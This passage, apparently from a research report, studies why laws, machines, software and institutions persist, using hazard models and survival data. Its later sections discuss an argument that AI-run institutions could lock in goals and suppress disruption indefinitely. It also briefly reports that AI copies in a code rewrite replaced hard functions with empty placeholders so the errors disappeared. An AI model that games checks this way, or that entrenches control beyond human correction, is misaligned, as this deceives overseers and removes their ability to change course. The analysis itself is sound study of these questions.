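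Howell applied this reasoning after the 2010 elections, when Republicans took nearly a quarter of the Democrats' seats in the House. He expected spending cuts to fall mostly on programmes from President Obama's first two years, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes from the Clinton years were almost out of reach. They had already survived Republican control of Congress and the White House for much of the 2000s, which the newer programmes had not yet faced.

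Opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the best known of the newer laws, first had a real chance to repeal it in 2017, when it was seven years old and Republicans again held both Congress and the presidency. Repeal fell one vote short in the Senate. The law's first six years are not strong evidence of durability, because Obama could veto any repeal until January 2017. The number of changes of government since a law was enacted is often a better measure than its age of how thoroughly opponents have tested it.

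*The Hazards of Precedent* examines about 50,000 opinions of the Illinois Supreme Court from 1819 to 2005. Later decisions overruled only 413 of them, and the cumulative chance of a precedent being overruled levels off at around 1%. In some periods, however, the risk of being overruled rose for precedents of every age.

### Policies that barely passed

A popular policy is more likely both to pass and to stay in force, so comparing adopted policies with rejected ones mostly measures popularity. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by studying close referendums in US states since 1900 (Stanford IRISS, *Zach Freitas-Groff*). A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably very similar to one that gets 49.5%, and something as minor as rain on polling day could have reversed either result.

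He assembled the histories of more than 800 policies whose vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates how a policy's later status varies with its vote share on each side of the threshold and measures the jump at the threshold. Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by about 40 percentage points or more. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and referendums abroad showed a similar pattern.

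The gap between the two groups narrows mainly because defeated proposals come back. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to local land conservation votes. Places where a proposal barely failed later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed. In Freitas-Groff's data, many defeated policies passed within a few years or decades, after which the gap stayed fairly level.

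This is strong evidence that adoption itself has lasting effects. If voters' wishes alone decided which policies were in force, a few hundred votes in 1920 would make no difference today. But it does not show that the hazard of repeal falls with age. A policy with an 80% chance of surviving a century has an average hazard of about 0.22% a year, whether the risk is concentrated in the first decade or spread evenly.

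The levelling of the gap between adopted and defeated proposals doesn't show that policies settle in either. Suppose every adopted policy has a constant repeal risk of 0.22% a year. Suppose also that half of the defeated proposals have determined backers, who get them passed at a rate of 10% a year, and the other half never return. The gap would narrow quickly while the backed proposals passed and then nearly level off, even though the repeal risk never fell.

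| Years after the vote | In force if it barely passed | In force if it barely failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 20 | 96% | 42% | 54 points |
| 40 | 92% | 46% | 46 points |
| 100 | 80% | 41% | 39 points |

The gap shrinks quickly and then hardly changes, much as in the real data, even though no adopted policy has become safer. It levels off because, by then, the proposals that were going to return have already done so.

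The results apply most directly to evenly contested policies. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, since more of those would have passed eventually anyway.

### Why adopted policies stay in force

Berry and Howell's explanation is that interest groups outside a programme and officials inside it have time to organize in its defence. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Coate and Morris, in *Policy Persistence*, give an economic version, in which people who benefit from a policy act in ways that later make it worth more to them. A farmer might pay little to secure a new irrigation subsidy. Once she has planted an orchard that needs the water, losing the subsidy could ruin her, and she will lobby much harder to keep it. Coate and Morris show that this can leave everyone worse off than a different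 sequence of policies would.

Money already spent on compliance can weaken opposition to a rule in the same way. A factory owner who has installed expensive filters can't recover the money if the legislature repeals the pollution limit. He may even want to keep the limit, because new competitors would have to buy filters too. Both processes count as hardening, because the rule has to remain in force for the orchards to grow and the filters to be installed.

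Veto points are stages at which someone can block a change, such as a vote in a second chamber or a presidential signature. They make repeal difficult from the first day, so they can explain why the hazard of repeal is low but not why it would fall as a law ages, unless the law's supporters gain control of more veto points over time.

Freitas-Groff favours another explanation, inattention. Proposals reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high, and afterwards interest returns to normal. Policies that continued to attract interest persisted less. He finds no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build support over time.

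Inattention and feedback can lower a rule's hazard of repeal by the same amount but leave it with very different chances of surviving a crisis. Suppose legislators reconsider a new rule in 20% of years and repeal it 10% of the time when they do, for a hazard of 2% a year. Twenty years later, the hazard is 0.2%. If legislators have lost interest, they reconsider the rule in only 2% of years but would still repeal it 10% of the time. If the rule has gained defenders, legislators still reconsider it in 20% of years but repeal it only 1% of the time. When a scandal forces a vote, the neglected rule is ten times as likely to be repealed as the defended one.

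Inattention also keeps rejected policies from being adopted, since legislators who forget about a policy are no more likely to adopt it than to repeal it. Feedback protects only policies that are in force. A fall in hazard caused by inattention is therefore not hardening, even though it closely follows the rule's age.

The disagreement with Berry and Howell may arise because the studies cover different kinds of policy. A federal programme has a budget, staff and people who receive its money, while a ballot measure on how a state conducts its elections may have none of these. Feedback is more plausible for rules that pay or employ people or require large investments, and inattention is the better guess for other rules.

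### Rules that survive only on paper

A rule can also lose its effect without anyone repealing it, which political scientists call drift. The US federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009 under a 2007 law. Congress had not raised it again by 2025, when prices were about 50% higher, so the same wage bought about a third less. Survival data would still record the $7.25 rate as intact after 16 years.

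Courts can strengthen or weaken a rule's effect. Judges have more reason to adapt a law through interpretation when they believe the legislature will almost never amend it, as with the Sherman Act of 1890, America's first major competition law. The wording then stays the same while its legal meaning changes several times.

If a rule has a repeal hazard of h and loses a fraction d of its effect each year, its expected effect at age t is

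exp(−ht) × exp(−dt) = exp(−(h + d)t).

Drift therefore lowers the expected effect as much as an extra hazard of d would. At the 0.22% annual repeal risk from the close-vote example, half of all rules would remain unrepealed after about 310 years. If they also lost 2.5% of their effect a year, roughly the rate for the minimum wage, their expected effect would halve in about 25 years.

Veto points make this worse because they often let one group block repeal and another block an update. Opponents of a minimum wage don't need the votes to abolish it if they can block increases long enough for inflation to erode it. Legislators can guard against this by linking the wage to prices when they pass the law, so that it keeps its value even if Congress never revisits the law.

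## Can a maintained system avoid wearing out?

A law can lose its effect because nobody updates it, but most machines have someone whose job is to keep them working. Continued maintenance can hold a system's failure rate steady even if every part wears out. Copying can also protect stored information, including a trained AI model, from almost any local accident. But it does not stop a system from becoming outdated, remove a flaw that all the copies share, or replace maintainers who have gone.

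### The bathtub curve

Engineers often describe the hazard of a machine part as the sum of three risks. Some parts leave the factory with defects, and this risk falls as the defective ones break. Accidents can happen at any age, so their hazard is constant. Wear-out is a rise in hazard as damage accumulates. Plotted against age, the total falls, stays low for a while and then climbs, like the outline of a bathtub. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which plans the upkeep of computers in space, gives the formula

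h(a) = h₀ + h₁·e^(−a/τ) + h₂·(a/η)^(β−1),

where a is the part's age. The constant h₀ is the accident risk, the middle term is the risk from defects, which fades at a speed set by τ, and the last term is wear. The hazards add because the part fails from whichever cause strikes first. In this invented example, the risk from defects starts at 9% a year and the risk from wear grows with the cube of age.

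| Age | Defects | Accidents | Wear | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 0% | 10% a year |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1% | 0% | 2.2% a year |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% a year |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% a year |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 5% a year |
| 15 | 0% | 1% | 13.5% | 14.5% a year |

Arnold, Chukova and Hayakawa (2023), in *Bayesian non-parametric specification of bathtub shaped hazard rate functions*, note that a single machine can show the same pattern. A loading vehicle in a Swedish mine broke down often when it was new and when it was old, but less often in between. Sorting among vehicles can't explain this, but the early fall in breakdowns may be due entirely to sorting among the vehicle's parts, if mechanics replaced the defective ones first.

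Manufacturers sometimes run products before selling them so that the defective ones fail in the factory, a practice called burn-in. Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, urge caution about burn-in because they find it unlikely that any real product's hazard is already falling at age zero. A weak solder joint, for instance, usually has to heat and cool many times before it breaks. If most weak joints last about 100 hours, a 20-hour burn-in would catch few of them.

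### Aircraft parts and hard drives

By the late 1970s, United Airlines had plotted the risk of failure against age for many kinds of aircraft parts. Only 4% followed the bathtub curve, and another 2% had a clear wear-out phase without the early peak. For 5%, the hazard rose gradually, without a clear start to wear-out. For the remaining 89%, the hazard was roughly constant, either from the start or after an initial rise or fall. According to SUBMEPP's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, curves like these helped dispel the belief that equipment generally follows the bathtub curve.

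The parts that did wear out were mostly simple ones, such as tyres and brake pads. A generator can fail in many ways, each typical of a different age, so its failures don't cluster around any one age. But the airline counted age from manufacture or from the last overhaul or repair, so its curves would not show any ageing that an overhaul had failed to reverse.

The airline also found that scheduled overhauls could do more harm than good, because a freshly overhauled machine may have new defects. For one jet engine whose hazard rose with age, an overhaul at 2,000 hours would have cut failures from 552 to 416 per million hours of operation, but increased workshop visits from 552 to 718.

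Hard drives come closer to the bathtub curve. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analysed 504,624 drives belonging to Backblaze, a cloud-storage company. The failure rate fell early in life and rose gently later. Doubling a drive's age increased its wear hazard by about 50%, whereas in the bathtub curve that storage researchers commonly use, the wear hazard quadruples.

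The fleet's curve also combines models with very different hazard patterns. Amer and Long fitted a separate Weibull curve to each of the 21 models with the most failures, and the shape parameter ranged from 0.57 (a falling hazard) to 4.04 (a very steeply rising one).

The Seagate ST3000DM001 had the steepest curve, and age explains only part of it. Among drives of this model that were one to two years old, the failure rate was 6 per 100 drive-years in spring 2013, 61 in summer 2014 and 28 in early 2015. The records don't show what else raised the rate in 2014, but it affected older drives more, since those aged two to three failed at a rate of 178 per 100 drive-years that summer.

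The effects of age and date are harder to separate for newer drive models. One of Amer and Long's statistical models has no calendar trend. Another has steeper wear-out, offset by a fleet-wide failure rate that falls by 13% a year. For one widely used drive, the first model gives a 61% chance of lasting 15 years. The second gives 79% if the improvement continues for the drive's whole life, and 52% if it has ended. Only 2% of the recorded operating time comes from drives more than eight years old, which is too little to show which forecast is right.

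### What a repair does to a machine's age

All these curves describe the risk of the next failure. The risk after that failure depends on the repair. Replacing a part resets its age to zero. Minimal repair only gets the part running again, so its hazard is the same just after the repair as just before the failure.

Suppose a pump's hazard rises by two percentage points a year, reaching 20% at age ten. Such a pump lasts 8.9 years on average. An owner who installs a new one after every failure can expect about 0.75 failures in the first decade and 1.1 in each decade after that. With minimal repair, the expected number of failures by age t is the cumulative hazard, H(t), so the owner can expect one failure in the first decade, three in the second and five in the third.

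In a machine with many parts, even replacing one is close to a minimal repair. A new bearing in a 20-year-old generator leaves everything else 20 years old. Engineers can sometimes do better than either kind of repair by redesigning the part that failed. The machine may then have a lower hazard than when it was new. That would be real hardening, because the engineers learned of the weakness by running the machine.

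A large system can settle at a steady failure rate even though all its parts wear out. If a factory installs 1,000 of these pumps on the same day and replaces each one when it fails, about ten will fail in the first year. By around the tenth year, the factory has a mix of old and new pumps, and about 113 fail every year from then on. The study of orbital data centres recommends staggering replacements from the start, because equipment of the same age tends to wear out together and overwhelm the maintenance crew.

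The factory's total would not show that individual pumps age. It would stay level only while the factory could still buy replacements as good as the old pumps.

### Three copies and a shared cause

A system can survive the failure of a part if something else can do that part's job. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a file in different cities. Each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in any month, independently of the others, and the staff replace any missing copies at the end of the month. The archive loses the file only if all three copies disappear in the same month. The chance of that is 0.01³, or one in a million, in any month and about 0.0012% over a year.

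Now add a cause that would destroy every copy at once, such as a faulty software update, with a chance of 0.1% a year.

| Copies | Annual chance of losing the file, independent losses only | With the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 0.0012% | 0.101% |
| 4 | 0.000012% | 0.100% |

With three copies, the shared cause accounts for almost 99% of the remaining risk, so a fourth copy adds almost no protection. The shared cause reduces the file's half-life from about 58,000 years to 685.

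Amer and Long ran a more realistic version of this calculation. They simulated groups of drives that store data redundantly, with repairs taking a week on average. In one simulation, each drive's failure rate varied independently from year to year. In another, the drives in a group shared this variation, along with other uncertainties about the failure rate.

| Group of drives | Chance of data loss in ten years, separate risks | Shared risks | Increase |
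|---|---|---|---|
| 8, can lose 1 | 0.98% | 1.8% | about 2 times |
| 10, can lose 2 | 0.0043% | 0.032% | about 7 times |
| 20, can lose 3 | 0.00015% | 0.012% | about 80 times |

The average failure rate per drive was similar in both versions (2.9% and 3.3% a year), so most of the increase came from failures bunching together. Sharing was most harmful in the groups with the most redundancy, because their safety depends on several drives not failing at once. These figures show how much the assumption matters, but not how strongly real drives in the same group fail together, which can't be determined from Backblaze's records.

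### Error correction in AI systems

The best-known argument that digital systems could escape decay is in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The report argues that an institution run by AGI systems could preserve detailed goals for millions of years, partly because computers can correct errors in stored data.

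The simplest way to protect stored data is to keep several copies of each bit and take the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Computers can protect calculations similarly, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion would roughly double it.

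These methods require errors to be independent. Finnveden and colleagues consider that a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not for larger events. If a meteor hits a computer, no code stored on it will help. They propose keeping copies in many places and replacing each one as it is lost, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable arrangements could become very hard to end, concludes that a digital entity could preserve its control "without error in perpetuity". That does not follow from the original argument, which allows that a catastrophe or deliberate action could still end that control. Keeping a perfect record of a goal is also easier than keeping control of a country.

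Finnveden and colleagues also accept that AI systems may change their behaviour even if the stored goals they pursue remain intact. An AI system has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, new experiences might shift them. They suggest consulting fresh copies of the original system on important decisions, or taking a majority vote among many copies with slightly different experiences.

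A vote among copies removes only the errors they make independently. If each of 11 copies misjudges one case in ten at random, the majority is wrong in about three cases in 10,000. If all 11 misjudge the same cases because they had the same training, the majority is still wrong one time in ten. To find shared errors, the institution would need outside tests or a way to inspect the systems' reasoning. Finnveden and colleagues propose both. They add that a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from confusing situations, although this would make it less able to adapt.

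### Failures in large computing clusters

Today's AI hardware fails often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs (the processors that train AI models) that a group of companies used to train a language model in 2025. The operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or one for every 4.5 years of GPU operation. Lablup also cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one every three hours, but the rate per GPU is similar, at one for every 5.8 years of operation.

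Other clusters have done much worse. *GPUAlert* (2026) cites another study of Meta's machines, in which jobs using 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before their first failure. That is one failure for every 11 months of combined GPU time, although the studies don't all count the same events.

A system with enough parts will be interrupted often, even if each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs where each network link lasts five years on average, the first failure would probably come within half an hour.

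Training can still succeed because operators regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. After a failure, they restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only some computing time. But restarting doesn't always work. In Lablup's records, the software made 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 series, and only four series succeeded. Manual attempts had an even lower success rate.

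The failures also do not look independent. Three of the cluster's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job. Lablup warns that some of these exclusions were precautions rather than responses to confirmed faults, but the pattern suggests that a few machines were much more likely to fail than the rest. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper presenting a simulator for AI clusters, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which operators can avoid by not using the servers prone to them.

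All the machines in Lablup's cluster also read from the same storage system, which became a bottleneck when about 60 were working together. Choosing different machines could not avoid this bottleneck, and it had not appeared in tests on two to four machines.

### A perfect copy of an outdated model

Error correction keeps a model exactly as it was, but the world around it keeps changing. Storage researchers, for example, use the bathtub curve in their simulations. Anyone can copy its few constants without error, but Amer and Long found that they describe the drives of the mid-2010s tolerably and current drives poorly. In tests, the curve predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred.

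A forecast can become less accurate as time passes since the last update. In the same study, one of Amer and Long's statistical models assumed that the fleet's underlying failure rate would, on average, stop improving. Its forecasts were typically about 27% too high one year after its last data, 63% too high after two years and 120% too high after three. These errors reflect one mistaken assumption about hard drives, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly a language model would become outdated.

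Whether a maintained AI system avoids wearing out depends on how fast its tasks change. Suppose a system answers 95% of tax law questions correctly when it is released, and 50% of those affected by later changes to the law. If such changes affect 10% of the previously unaffected questions each year, its accuracy will fall to about 77% after five years, even if every bit of the model is intact.

Retraining the model on recent law would restore its accuracy, but it would also change the numbers that error correction protects. Someone then has to decide which changes are improvements and which are damage. This is harder if the system is meant to preserve particular goals, because each retraining could shift them.

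An institution that refuses to update its systems risks losing ground to those that update theirs. Finnveden and colleagues expect this pressure to fade once a civilization has invented all major technologies, because no new ones will upset its institutions.

### When maintenance stops

The archive's three copies keep the file safe only because the staff replace any that go missing. If the staff leave, each copy still has a constant 1% monthly risk of loss, but the hazard for the whole file rises as copies disappear. The chance of losing all three within ten years is then 34%, compared with 0.012% if the monthly replacements had continued (leaving aside the shared cause). On average, the last copy would disappear about 15 years after the staff left.

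The maintainer's reliability can therefore matter far more than that of the copies. If the archive has a 1% chance each year of closing without a successor, the chance of losing the file within a century is about 57%. Keeping another copy in the same archive would delay the loss by only a few years. Many organizations are less dependable. The listed North American companies discussed earlier disappeared at almost 6% a year, although a buyer could sometimes have carried on the work.

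AI systems might do the maintenance. Finnveden and colleagues point out that these systems would not age or die, and that an institution could keep spare copies of them. But they would still need electricity and replacement chips, and copies in different cities may depend on the same few suppliers. If the maintainers are all copies of one model, they may also overlook the same fault. Using different models and suppliers would reduce these risks, but the maintainers might then disagree about which version of a damaged file is correct.

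## Why do old software and digital standards last so long?

Software has no parts that wear out, and its operators can copy it to a new machine when the old one fails. An old program or standard therefore usually lasts until people decide to replace it. Many people have put off that decision for decades, sometimes because the program still does its job and sometimes because replacing it would cost too much.

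### Old programs on new machines

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which of their old computer systems most needed modernizing. The agencies named 69, and *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) identifies the 11 most pressing. These 11 were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated programming languages such as COBOL, a business language from 1959 that many banks still use. Seven had known security weaknesses that agencies could not fix without modernizing the system.

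The hardware is often much newer than the software. One Treasury system for processing taxes was 51 years old, but its oldest hardware was six months old.

GAO had drawn up a similar list in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing 28 of the 65 systems on it, including three of the ten most critical. Assuming a constant rate, the hazard was about 10% a year for a listed system and 6% for a critical one. Agencies had finished three of the six critical systems that were under 45 years old in 2019 and none of the four older ones. Older systems may be harder to replace, but even if age made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that none of the three finished critical systems came from the oldest four.

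These lists can't show how the hazard changes with age, because they leave out every system agencies had already retired and because GAO's scoring favoured older systems. According to the consultancy CGI, a bill introduced in the House in April 2026 would require agencies to inventory all their legacy systems. Repeated inventories would let researchers count how many systems agencies retire at each age.

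### Does old code become less likely to change?

Open-source projects record every change to their code, so researchers can measure how old each line was when someone altered or deleted it. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, did this for 89 long-running projects. In the typical project, half of all lines lasted less than 2.37 years. They fitted a Weibull curve to each project's lines, and the shape parameter was always below 1, with a median of 0.52, which means that lines became less likely to be altered or deleted as they aged. A project with these two median values would have a hazard of about 23% a year for one-year-old lines and 8% for ten-year-old ones.

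Because each project has its own curve, the decline can't come only from unstable projects losing their code first. This check matters because projects differ widely in how quickly they remove code. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 projects that use TypeScript. The hazard of removal was 12.5 times as high in a project near the top of the range as in one near the bottom.

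Each project also contains many modules, or separate parts, and some are more settled than others. Lines in the less settled modules tend to disappear sooner, so a growing share of the surviving lines are in settled ones. This could lower a project's overall hazard even if no line became safer, as in the earlier example of the government agencies. Neither study estimated how the hazard changes with age within a module, so it is unclear how much of the decline would also appear there.

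Modules probably explain much of why old software lasts. Of the 11 million deletions that Gurov recorded, 45% came from developers removing whole files, and another 19% came from edits that cut more than 100 lines from a file. Gurov's models correctly predicted which of two lines from the same project developers would remove sooner only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

Sorting does not explain everything. It should narrow the difference in hazard between two kinds of line as they age, and it did for declarations, which introduce variables and functions. Developers removed declarations at half the rate of control-flow lines, such as "if" statements, during the first 90 days, and at about the same rate afterwards. But they removed lines containing expressions at about the same rate as control-flow lines at first, and then about 80% faster between 90 days and a year.

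How long code lasts also depends on what counts as an ending. Half of the lines in Gurov's data were gone within 3.0 years, but counting moved and edited lines as deleted would cut that to 1.3 years. The 3.0-year figure is probably somewhat high, because the method missed about a quarter of real deletions. An earlier version of the study, *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)*, described a "stabilize-or-die" phase ending at about 96 days. Gurov has since withdrawn that claim, because 96 days was only the median age of the lines that had already been deleted. The risk of deletion falls steadily, without a threshold.

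Some code survives only because nobody works on it any more, so its hazard rate is close to zero even though it is nearly useless. In PeerJ's *Review History*, a referee of the 2021 study pointed out that code in a discontinued project may persist "in a zombie state".

### How a program becomes hard to replace

Spinellis and colleagues suggest that old lines of code may survive because they have proved their worth, or because developers are wary of changing anything that works. Developers can have good reasons for this caution, and those reasons build up over time.

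Suppose a government department writes a payroll program. At first only the payroll office uses it. Then the pension office starts reading its files, followed by the tax authority and the budget office. Anyone who replaces the program now has to test or rebuild all those connections.

The other offices also design their programs around what the payroll program does, including its mistakes. If it wrongly rounds half-cents down and the pension program corrects for that, fixing the rounding will make the pensions wrong. Any replacement must therefore match the old program's behaviour, even where that differs from the manual. Engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright.

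Meanwhile, the people who wrote the program retire. Their successors can keep it running, but may not know why it treats employees hired before 1984 differently. They have to find out before they can safely leave that rule out of a new version. GAO reports that agencies struggle to find people who know COBOL and sometimes pay extra for them.

Finally, the new program often has to take over all at once. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts from its former owner's system to a new one over a single weekend. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. Moving gradually reduces this risk, but the organization then has to run both systems and keep their records consistent.

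Replacing an old system costs money up front, and the savings come slowly. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Twenty-four of them were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, but only 11 had saved anything so far, a combined $13.5 million. An official who pays for a replacement may leave the job before it saves any money.

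Suppose a new payroll program would save $2 million a year for ten years. It costs $5 million to build, plus $1 million for each system connected to the old program, which gains one connection a year. Replacement then pays for itself until the old program is 15 years old. If half of such projects fail and save nothing, replacement pays for itself, on average, only until the old program is five.

The worry that a replacement system will fail is realistic. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. The fourth had reached five medical centres when the department paused it in 2023 after complaints from veterans and clinicians.

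The growth in connections counts as hardening in the strict sense, because the program has to stay in use to acquire them. If the department had kept other offices from connecting to the program, replacing it at age 30 would take far less work. But running costs also rise with age, and eventually an agency may have no choice but to replace a system. GAO reports that 105 of the 138 older systems that US air traffic control uses are unsustainable or may become so, partly because spare parts and expertise are running out.

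### Leaving IPv4

Replacement is harder still when nobody owns the whole system. Most devices on the internet still use version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), which dates from 1981 and allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1995, engineers published a successor, IPv6, which allows vastly more. A device that uses only one version can't communicate directly with a device that uses only the other.

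Huston (2025) explains in *How We Measure* that engineers could see the address shortage coming by 1990. The internet was doubling in size every year, and one important class of address would have run out in 1994. Engineers delayed the shortage by abandoning the fixed classes, and network operators later let many devices share one address. Both changes made the move to IPv6 less urgent.

In April 2026, IPv6 use reached 50% on Google's measure for the first time, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) by APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The engineer Randy Bush objected that this mostly reflects people watching YouTube. He wrote in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026) that IPv6's share was only about 10% at a Seattle exchange where networks swap traffic. One exchange isn't representative either, but the difference suggests that Google's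 figure overstates how far the whole internet has moved to IPv6.

Even with half of users able to use IPv6, IPv4 is not close to disappearing. A shop whose website worked only over IPv6 would lose half its customers, or one in twenty if 95% of users could use it. The shop therefore supports both versions, and it can't stop paying for IPv4 until almost everyone else has moved. That could take a long time, since SIDN's *IPv6 capability now past 50 per cent in APAC region as well* reports that 52% of users in North America can use IPv6, compared with 28% in greater Europe and 4% in Africa. In *IPv6 capability reaches 50% in the Asia Pacific region* (2025), APNIC expected the two versions to run side by side for the foreseeable future. It noted that broadband companies replace their equipment slowly, while investment in 5G speeds up the change on mobile networks.

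IPv4 replaced an older protocol quickly. The ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, had only a few hundred computers when it officially switched to IPv4 on 1 January 1983. A similar switch today would involve billions of devices. IPv4 became harder to replace because people kept building on it, so its durability comes more from the internet's growth than from its age.

The role of IPv4 addresses has also changed. IPv4's designers intended each address to identify one device, but a single address may now serve a household or thousands of phone customers. JavaScript, a programming language created in 1995 to add small effects to web pages, is now also used to write large programs that run on servers. Both would appear in survival data as unbroken successes, although neither does quite what its designers had in mind.

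### Useful or just expensive to remove?

People may keep an old program because they would choose it again or only because replacing it costs too much. The program's age doesn't show which reason applies, but one test is whether people still keep it when replacement becomes cheaper.

Both reasons can apply to the same system. The Treasury's old programs still process taxes, so they clearly work. The Defense Department's 60-year-old contracts system has lasted at least partly because replacing it is expensive. The department drew up a plan to modernize it in 2015 but never carried it out because the money went to other priorities.

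In May 2026, AI greatly reduced the work of replacing one program's code. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Mistakes in this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The Rust language catches many such mistakes automatically. But as Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a rewrite would have taken a small team a full year, with no time for other improvements, so he planned to stay with Zig.

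Instead, he used many copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, which translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for errors, and another made corrections. The first complete draft did not run, and at one point it had about 16,000 errors. The copies then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and those 23 passed later.

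There were also false starts in which some copies interfered with each other's work or replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders to make the errors disappear.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so his account needs outside confirmation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained Bun version 1.4.0, although the latest public release was 1.3.14. This finding supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already using the Rust version, but it doesn't show whether that version has fewer bugs.

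Sumner writes that until very recently, choosing a programming language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. Bun's Zig code had lasted five years, but once translation took little work, he replaced it within weeks.

### Would AI make old systems easier to replace?

Bun was unusually easy to replace, for reasons that don't apply to most government systems or to IPv4.

| Obstacle to replacement | Bun | A 50-year-old tax system | IPv4 |
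|---|---|---|---|
| Other systems depend on it | The translation kept the same behaviour | Many connections to test or rebuild | Billions of devices and websites |
| Its behaviour is the specification | About a million automatic checks record it | Some rules may exist only in the code | Published standards cover most of it |
| The people who understood it have left | Its creator ran the project | Many have retired | Current engineers know it well |
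| The switch has to happen all at once | Users can stay on the old version for a while | Tax collection can't stop | Nobody can order every network to move |

AI could help with some of these obstacles, for example by explaining old COBOL code or writing tests for it. But the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled with planning, cost and unhappy users as well as software. If writing code is 30% of the cost of a $100 million replacement, free code would still leave a $70 million bill. Cheaper code would do even less to remove IPv4, because the owners of many separate networks still have to act. GAO's count of finished modernizations ends in February 2025, 15 months before the Bun project, so it can't show whether AI has sped up government replacements.

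If replacement becomes much cheaper, that will be a period effect. Systems that have lasted mainly because they were expensive to remove will be the most vulnerable, and their long survival will be a poor predictor of how much longer they last. The effect could also reverse if access to AI models were restricted. Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls made the model Sumner used temporarily unavailable.

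AI may also make old systems cheaper to keep, by doing the work of the COBOL programmers agencies can't find. In the payroll example, ignoring the risk of failure, halving the cost of replacement would make replacing the program worthwhile until it was 35 years old instead of 15. But if AI also made the old program so much cheaper to run that replacing it saved only $1 million a year, replacement would again be worthwhile only until the program was 15.

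## Would enforcement by AI make an arrangement harden with age?

AI may make old software cheaper to replace, but a government could use AI to guard an arrangement against anyone who wanted to change it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI-run institutions could last for an extremely long time. Their argument gives reasons to expect a very low risk of reversal once the system is in place, but much less reason to expect that risk to keep falling with age.

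### Preserving a goal, carrying it out and defending it

The argument starts with how an institution could preserve its goal. A written constitution leaves gaps that later judges have to fill. With AGI, founders could instead store an artificial mind that had studied the goal and discussed with them how to apply it in many difficult cases. Error correction and spare copies would keep this mind intact, so the institution could still consult it centuries later.

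The institution also has to carry out the goal. Human officials have ambitions and opinions of their own, so Finnveden and colleagues imagine AI systems doing all the essential work, from commanding the army to producing energy. The founders would first have to solve the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. They would then have to keep those goals from shifting as the systems learned. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for these founders than in general, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without competitors could use slow and expensive safety methods.

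Finally, the institution has to prevent disruption. Here the argument assumes the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber people, and it could watch anyone who might build a rival army. In 2022, renting processors with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall.

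They claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They think the arguments that the goal could be preserved and disruption prevented are solid, but they are less sure that the goal could be carried out, because they can't rule out every way an AI system's values might drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate.

### Which causes of reversal would remain?

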